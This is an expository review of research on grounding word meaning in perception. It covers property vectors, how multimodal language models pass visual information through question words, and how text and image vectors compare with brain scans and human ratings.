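Property vectors are also useful because people can interpret them. Each number corresponds to a named property, such as being round, whereas the numbers in a skip-gram vector have no such labels. Bulat and colleagues used this to compare *woolly liberal* with *woolly mammoth*. The highest-scoring properties of *woolly* include being an animal, being a mammal and being brown. These all rank low for *liberal*, whose own top properties rank low for *woolly*. *Woolly* and *mammoth*, by contrast, share 48% of their 200 highest-scoring properties. Most of the other test pairs also showed more overlap in literal phrases than in metaphorical ones, which fits the idea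 that a metaphor joins words from two different domains.

Readable dimensions also make mistakes visible. The top properties of *woolly* include being a fruit, and the properties it shares with *mammoth* include both being small and being large. Nobody would notice errors like these in a skip-gram vector. They are not surprising, since the regression was trained only on nouns and then applied to adjectives.

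The oddest case is *liberal*, which scores highly for being a bird. Bulat and colleagues suggest that many of the properties predicted for abstract words are themselves metaphorical, and connect this with research suggesting that people represent abstract concepts through associations with many diverse things. But the score seems more likely to reflect a similarity between text vectors than how people think of liberals. The regression was trained only on concrete things such as animals, tools and clothes, so it has no properties suited to a political outlook. Some numbers in the text vector for *liberal* resemble those of birds, perhaps because both words occur near *wing*.

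The model uses no images. Its information about *liberal* or *woolly* comes entirely from text, because the property scores are weighted sums of the numbers in the text vector. Human knowledge enters only through the weights, which emphasise the differences between words that mattered to the people who listed properties. Much of that knowledge isn't perceptual either. For example, the norms for *dishwasher* include being an appliance and requiring soap.

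Later work suggests that text contains more of this information than the 2017 vectors captured. In *Seeing What Tastes Good*, Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025) extended McRae's norms to 1,854 concepts and tested how well simple classifiers could predict 278 properties from different models' vectors. They scored each model by its F-score minus the score expected from guessing, in percentage points. GloVe, an older set of text vectors, scored 39.1. Gemma, a language model trained only on text, scored 49.8, almost the same as the best image model's 50.1. That image model had learned from pictures paired with captions; one trained on images alone scored 47.0. The image models did well even on properties related to function and general knowledge, where one would expect text models to do better.

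The norms have faults that may partly explain these results. People tend to mention what is distinctive and easy to put into words, so McRae's participants listed teeth for tigers but not for cats. Oneata and colleagues had GPT-4o fill such gaps, which raised the number of concepts labelled as tasting good from 28 to 335. They also point out that a classifier can predict that something tastes good by recognising it as food. High scores on perceptual properties may therefore show only that a model sorts things into the right categories.

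### Inside models trained on images and text

The designs described so far keep text and perceptual data separate until a researcher combines them by a fixed rule. Multimodal large language models, which answer questions about pictures, learn how to combine the two. In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), with Shutova as senior author, traced where in the models this happens.

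In these models, an image encoder divides the picture into small patches and turns each one into a vector. The patch vectors go into a language model in front of the vectors for the words of the question. The language model then updates all the vectors in a series of layers, 40 of them in the largest model Zhang and colleagues used. It predicts the answer from the vector at the last position in the input. Information can pass from one position to another only through attention, a step in which each position takes a weighted mixture of information from the positions before it:

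weights = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M)

Q and K are tables of numbers computed from the current vectors, d is a constant that depends on their size, and softmax turns scores into weights that add up to 1. M normally stops a position from drawing on later ones by setting their scores to minus infinity, which makes their weights 0. Zhang and colleagues added more such entries to M. For example, they stopped the question words from receiving information from the picture by setting every score between a question word and a patch to minus infinity.

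They applied each block to about nine neighbouring layers at a time and measured the relative change in the probability of the correct answer. For example, a fall from 0.80 to 0.32 is a change of −60%. A large fall means the model was relying on that connection in those layers.

The team used four open models from the LLaVA family, with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The 5,525 questions, of six types, came from GQA, a collection of questions about real photographs. Some required a choice between two options, such as whether a door was made of wood or metal. Others were about where an object was, what two objects had in common, or whether either of two things was present. The team kept questions that most of the models answered correctly, because the aim was to find out how the models reach correct answers.

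In the 13-billion-parameter model, blocking the direct route from the picture to the last position made almost no difference for most question types. Blocking the route from the picture to the question words mattered much more. Doing so in roughly the first five layers lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 60% on average. Doing so around the tenth layer lowered it by about 21% on four of the six question types and by less on the other two. The first drop came mainly from blocking patches outside the objects in the question, and the second mainly from blocking patches showing those objects. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the question words first receive information about the picture as a whole and then about the relevant objects. In the middle layers, the combined information passes from the question words to the last position.

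The other models mostly behaved similarly. The version built on Llama 3 showed one fall instead of two, but separating the patches still revealed the same order. As a practical check, the team removed the image vectors from the last 20 layers of a related model. Accuracy stayed the same and the model took about 40% less time to answer, so the image vectors were no longer necessary in those layers.

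A performance score can't show why a model answered correctly. Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Vision to Language* that it may have used the picture, regularities in the wording, or both. They applied the same kind of blocking to models that choose between two descriptions of a video. Visual information entered mainly through the words of the descriptions, especially the nouns, while verbs mattered more when the descriptions differed in the order of events. Blocking can therefore show which words take in visual information in each model, even when two models are equally accurate.

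Blocking also has a weakness, because a model that loses one route may switch to another. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) instead ran a model on two pictures with the same question but different answers, and copied the vectors at the question words from the first run into the second. If the second run then gives the first run's answer, information from the picture was reaching the answer through the question words.

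For questions about the relative position of two objects, the answer followed the copied word vectors in 91% of cases with natural photographs. For naming an object, it did so in only 3%, because the model used the image vectors directly. Blocking that direct route didn't lower naming accuracy, because the model then used the words instead. Salazar and colleagues found much the same pattern in one of the LLaVA models that Zhang's team had used.

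So the route through the words is real, but Zhang and colleagues probably overstated how general it is. Their choice of questions may have contributed, because three of their six question types offer the model two options, and when Salazar and colleagues listed the possible answers in the prompt, naming an object also shifted towards the route through the words. The broad outline has held up, though. *Read Together, Answer Apart* (2026) still describes visual information as passing through the question words to reach the answer, and adds that earlier questions about a scene can help a model find the right part of the picture for later ones.

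The main result for the study of word meaning is that visual information changes the vectors at the words. In the 2016 experiment, *dog* had one vector from text and another averaged from ten photographs, and neither affected the other. In a LLaVA model, the vector at *dog* in a question includes information about the particular dog in the picture. Because that information is specific to one dog on one occasion, the vector isn't necessarily a better account of what *dog* means in general. Testing whether it is would require comparing word vectors from two language models, only one of them trained on images, without a picture in the input.

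## Comparing the models with brain activity and human ratings

A program can be good at finding metaphors without representing meaning as people do, so Shutova and others tested the models more directly by comparing word vectors with recordings of brain activity. In *Speaking, Seeing, Understanding*, Bulat, Clark and Shutova (2017) compared eight sets of text vectors with image vectors made as in the 2016 metaphor experiment.

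### Matching nouns to brain scans

The scans came from a 2008 study by Tom Mitchell and colleagues. Nine adults thought about the properties of 60 concrete nouns while an fMRI scanner tracked blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity. The nouns came from 12 categories, such as animals, tools and vegetables, and each appeared six times beside a line drawing. Bulat and her co-authors averaged the six scans for each noun and used the 500 small blocks of brain tissue that responded most consistently.

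In the test, a program receives two nouns and two unlabelled scans and matches each noun to a scan. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50. The program tries all 1,770 possible pairs of nouns for each participant.

A word vector and a scan can't be compared directly, because their numbers measure different things. Similarity-based decoding therefore describes each noun by its similarity to other nouns. Suppose the two test nouns are *carrot* and *pliers*. The program correlates the word vector for *carrot* with the vectors for the 58 remaining nouns. This gives a profile of 58 numbers, which should be high for other vegetables and low for furniture. The program makes a profile for *pliers* in the same way. It then makes a profile for each unlabelled scan by correlating that scan with the scans for the same 58 nouns.

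Finally, the program compares the word profiles with the scan profiles. If *carrot* correlates at 0.4 with the first scan and *pliers* at 0.3 with the second, that pairing scores 0.7. If the opposite pairing scores 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, the program chooses the first pairing. This method needs no training.

The other two methods predict a scan for each test noun and check which real scan the prediction most resembles. Similarity-based encoding combines the scans for the other nouns, giving more weight to nouns whose word vectors are similar to the test noun's. Regression uses the other 58 nouns to estimate how each number in a word vector relates to activity in each block of brain tissue.

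| Vectors | Regression | Encoding | Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best text-only model | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Word associations | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Images | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Images plus word associations | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The word-association vectors record which words people think of when they see a given word. Images beat every text model with all three methods. The difference was statistically significant except in the regression comparison with Mitchell's own text model, which counts how often a noun occurs near 25 verbs of sensing and acting. Bulat and colleagues conclude that visual information predicts brain activity for concrete nouns better than linguistic information does.

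Much of this success came from telling categories apart. When both test nouns belonged to the same category, such as *dog* and *cat*, the models that combined images with text or word associations scored only 0.61 to 0.63.

Adding text or word associations to the images brought no significant gain. But this may be weak evidence about whether text can contribute, because the published decoding scores for the image model and both combined models are suspiciously similar, matching to two decimal places for all nine participants. The image numbers probably dominated the joined vectors so heavily that the text or association numbers hardly affected the program's choices.

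### The object and its surroundings

*Deconstructing multimodality* (Davis, Bulat and colleagues, 2019; Shutova was senior author) tested which part of a photograph matters, the object or its surroundings. A photograph of a carrot, for example, may also show a chopping board and a kitchen. The study used the same scans and decoding method, but only 50 of the nouns. The researchers made two versions of each photograph, one cropped to the object and one with a black rectangle over the object, leaving only the surroundings.

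Davis and colleagues used two image collections. In Visual Genome, people had drawn boxes around the objects. For the second, they took 60 pictures per noun from Google Images and had a neural network draw the boxes.

| Vectors | Hand-annotated photographs | Google photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Object | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Surroundings | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Whole image | 0.71 | 0.80 |
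| Text plus whole image | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Text, object and surroundings | 0.81 | 0.82 |

With the hand-annotated photographs from Visual Genome, the object alone did significantly better than the surroundings or the whole image. Text combined with the object and surroundings also did significantly better than text combined with the whole image. With the Google photographs, the object again did significantly better than the surroundings, but the whole image did just as well as the object. Davis and colleagues attribute this difference to the Visual Genome photographs, which contain more objects on average.

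They report no significance test between images and text, and the differences are small. Images had a four-point advantage in 2017, but here they lead by one point with the Google photographs and trail by two with the hand-annotated ones. Since the brain data came from the same nine people, the change must be due to the choice of nouns, photographs and text vectors. An advantage that depends on such choices is weak evidence that the brain represents concrete nouns mainly visually.

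The gain from combining everything is also unreliable. With the hand-annotated photographs, the average rose from 0.79 for text alone to 0.81, but almost half of that increase came from one participant, whose score rose from 0.70 to 0.78.

The surroundings alone still did much better than chance, and for kitchen utensils they worked better than the object. A spoon may be easier to recognise as a kitchen item from the kitchen than from its shape. The black rectangle also revealed the object's size and proportions.

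### Without drawings, and with abstract words

The line drawings are the main weakness of Mitchell's data for this purpose. When someone looks at a drawing of a carrot, image vectors may match the brain's response to the drawing rather than its representation of the concept. Anderson, Bruni and colleagues (2015) partly answer this objection in *Reading visually embodied meaning from the brain*, where they found that image-based models could also decode brain activity when people read the names of objects. The image models did better in areas that process vision, and text models did better in areas that process language. This doesn't explain why image vectors beat text in 2017.

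A second experiment with written words gave a less favourable result for images. In *Visually Grounded and Textual Semantic Models Differentially Decode Brain Activity*, Anderson, Kiela and colleagues (2017) used scans of nine Italian speakers who read nouns connected with law and music, such as *handcuffs*, *violin* and *justice*, and imagined a situation for each. They split 67 nouns into a more concrete and a more abstract half and applied similarity-based decoding.

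For the concrete half of the nouns, accuracy was 70% with images and 76% with text, which was not a significant difference. For the abstract half, it was 58% with images and 68% with text, a significant difference. Combining the two gave 77% for concrete nouns and 68% for abstract ones, so images added almost nothing to text.

These results broadly fit the psychologist Allan Paivio's dual coding theory, which holds that the mind stores concrete concepts in both visual and verbal form but abstract concepts only in verbal form. Anderson and colleagues also acknowledge a simpler possible explanation, that image searches work badly for abstract words. For example, their search for *pitch* in the musical sense returned many images of football pitches.

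The drawings may not be the only reason the image-based model did better on Mitchell's data, because the two experiments differed in other ways. Even the "concrete" half of the Italian nouns had an average concreteness rating of 4.42 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.87 for Mitchell's nouns. The participants in the Italian experiment also imagined situations, which involve more than the look of an object. An experiment that showed the same concrete nouns with and without drawings would better test the drawings' effect.

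### Literal and metaphorical sentences

Shutova's group also tested image vectors against brain responses to metaphor. In *Decoding Brain Activity Associated with Literal and Metaphoric Sentence Comprehension*, Djokic, Maillard and colleagues (2020) analysed brain scans of 12 people reading 31 literal sentences, such as "She's squeezing the lemon", and 31 metaphorical sentences built on the same hand-action verbs. They made text and image vectors for the verb and its object, alone and in combination, and decoded the literal and metaphorical sentences separately.

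Across the whole brain, only the model that averaged the text vectors of the words in the phrase did significantly better than chance. It scored 0.69 for literal sentences and 0.71 for metaphors. The best image model scored 0.66 for both.

The surprising results were in two brain regions involved in planning and carrying out movement. The following figures are averages of the published scores for the five text models and the five image models in those regions.

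| Sentences | Text models | Image models |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Metaphorical | 0.55 | 0.67 |

Djokic and colleagues had expected images to help most with literal sentences, which describe things one can see. They suggest that pictures of a verb may capture a less obvious part of its literal meaning, such as the goal of an action or the people involved, and that this part is still relevant when the verb is used metaphorically. The verb pictures were the same for both kinds of sentence, so differences between them can't explain the reversal.

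This is the most interesting result for the idea that metaphor carries perceptual imagery, but the statistics are weak. The test compared ten scores for text with ten for images, one for each model in each region. The models within each group share many of the same vectors, so the ten scores are not independent. The scores also come from brain data averaged over all 12 people, so they don't show how consistent the pattern is across individuals. The result needs repeating with more sentences and readers.

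### When the text models are larger

All the text vectors above came from models that are small by today's standards. In *Experiential Semantic Information and Brain Alignment*, Bavaresco and Fernández (2025) tested newer models on brain scans of 36 people who read 320 nouns without pictures. Half the nouns named objects and half named events.

For each model, they computed the distance between the vectors of every pair of nouns, which gives 51,040 distances. They did the same with the scans and correlated the two lists. They also compared the models with human ratings of the nouns on 48 aspects of experience, such as vision, hand action and unpleasantness.

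The four main models form two pairs. VisualBERT extends BERT, an earlier language model, by training on pictures and text. SimCSE and MCSE both start from BERT and are trained further on sentences, but MCSE is also trained on 83,000 captioned photographs.

| Model | Trained on images | Correlation with human ratings | Correlation with brain activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | No | 0.53 | 0.23 |
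| VisualBERT | Yes | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| SimCSE | No | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| MCSE | Yes | 0.45 | 0.19 |

In both pairs, the model without images was significantly closer to people on both measures. When Bavaresco and Fernández removed what each image-trained model shared with its text-only counterpart, the image-trained model's correlation with brain activity was zero. The image-trained models' disadvantage was smaller for nouns that name objects, where BERT and VisualBERT did not differ significantly, but images gave no advantage even for these nouns.

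The human ratings had a correlation of 0.27 with brain activity, a higher correlation than any of the models had. Information about experience therefore helps to explain how the brain responds to words, but the models didn't get it from training on captioned photographs. Besides sights, the ratings cover feelings and actions, which photographs record poorly.

*Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) included larger models, with up to 7 billion parameters. Seventeen people saw 180 concepts, each in sentences, in clouds of related words and in pictures. The researchers picked out three brain regions that responded consistently to a concept in all three formats and compared them with 15 models. When given only text, models trained on images matched these regions about as well as the text models they were built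 from.

Adding the pictures to the models' input improved the match with brain activity, especially in a region next to areas for high-level vision. However, the brain data in that comparison also included responses to the pictures. The match may have improved because both the models and the brains were responding to pictures, or because the brain data were averaged over more scans. The improvement therefore doesn't show that image training changed how the models represented word meanings.

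Human ratings provide more evidence that learning from images helps. Xu and colleagues, who found that text-only models fell short on features tied to the senses and movement, also compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 and Google's PaLM with its successor Gemini. The newer model in each pair had learned from images as well as text. It improved most on aspects of meaning that were closely related to vision in people's ratings, such as how easy a word is to picture. How strongly an aspect was related to vision accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and 26% from PaLM to Gemini.

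But Xu and colleagues point out that the newer models differed in more than their training on images. In their figures for taste, two people agreed with each other more than GPT-3.5 agreed with a person, by 2.79 standard deviations, while for GPT-4 the gap was only 0.05. Photographs convey little about taste, so much of that improvement must have come from something else, such as more text or better training. Even so, *The Grounding Gap* (2026) tested 21 language models on listing properties of abstract concepts and found that they still differed consistently from humans.

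A fairer test gives a language model and its image-trained version the same text and nothing else. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this with three pairs of models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?*. They compared the models with brain activity and eye movements from 52 people reading 148 sentences from science and technology articles.

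Averaged over the whole cortex, the two versions matched brain activity equally well for practical purposes. But in two of the three pairs, the image-trained version better predicted when readers' eyes jumped back to earlier words. In the same two pairs, it also matched brain activity better relative to the text-only version as sentences became more visual. This effect was small, with visual content explaining 2.0% and 2.8% of the variation between sentences. Neither effect appeared in the third pair, where image training had changed the language model least.

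So images still seem to help slightly once text models are large, mostly with language about visible things. Even this benefit may not come from the pictures alone, because image training also exposes a model to captions, which describe visible things in words. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) reports that models trained on images and text fail to use their visual representations when they process text, which could help explain why the benefit is small.
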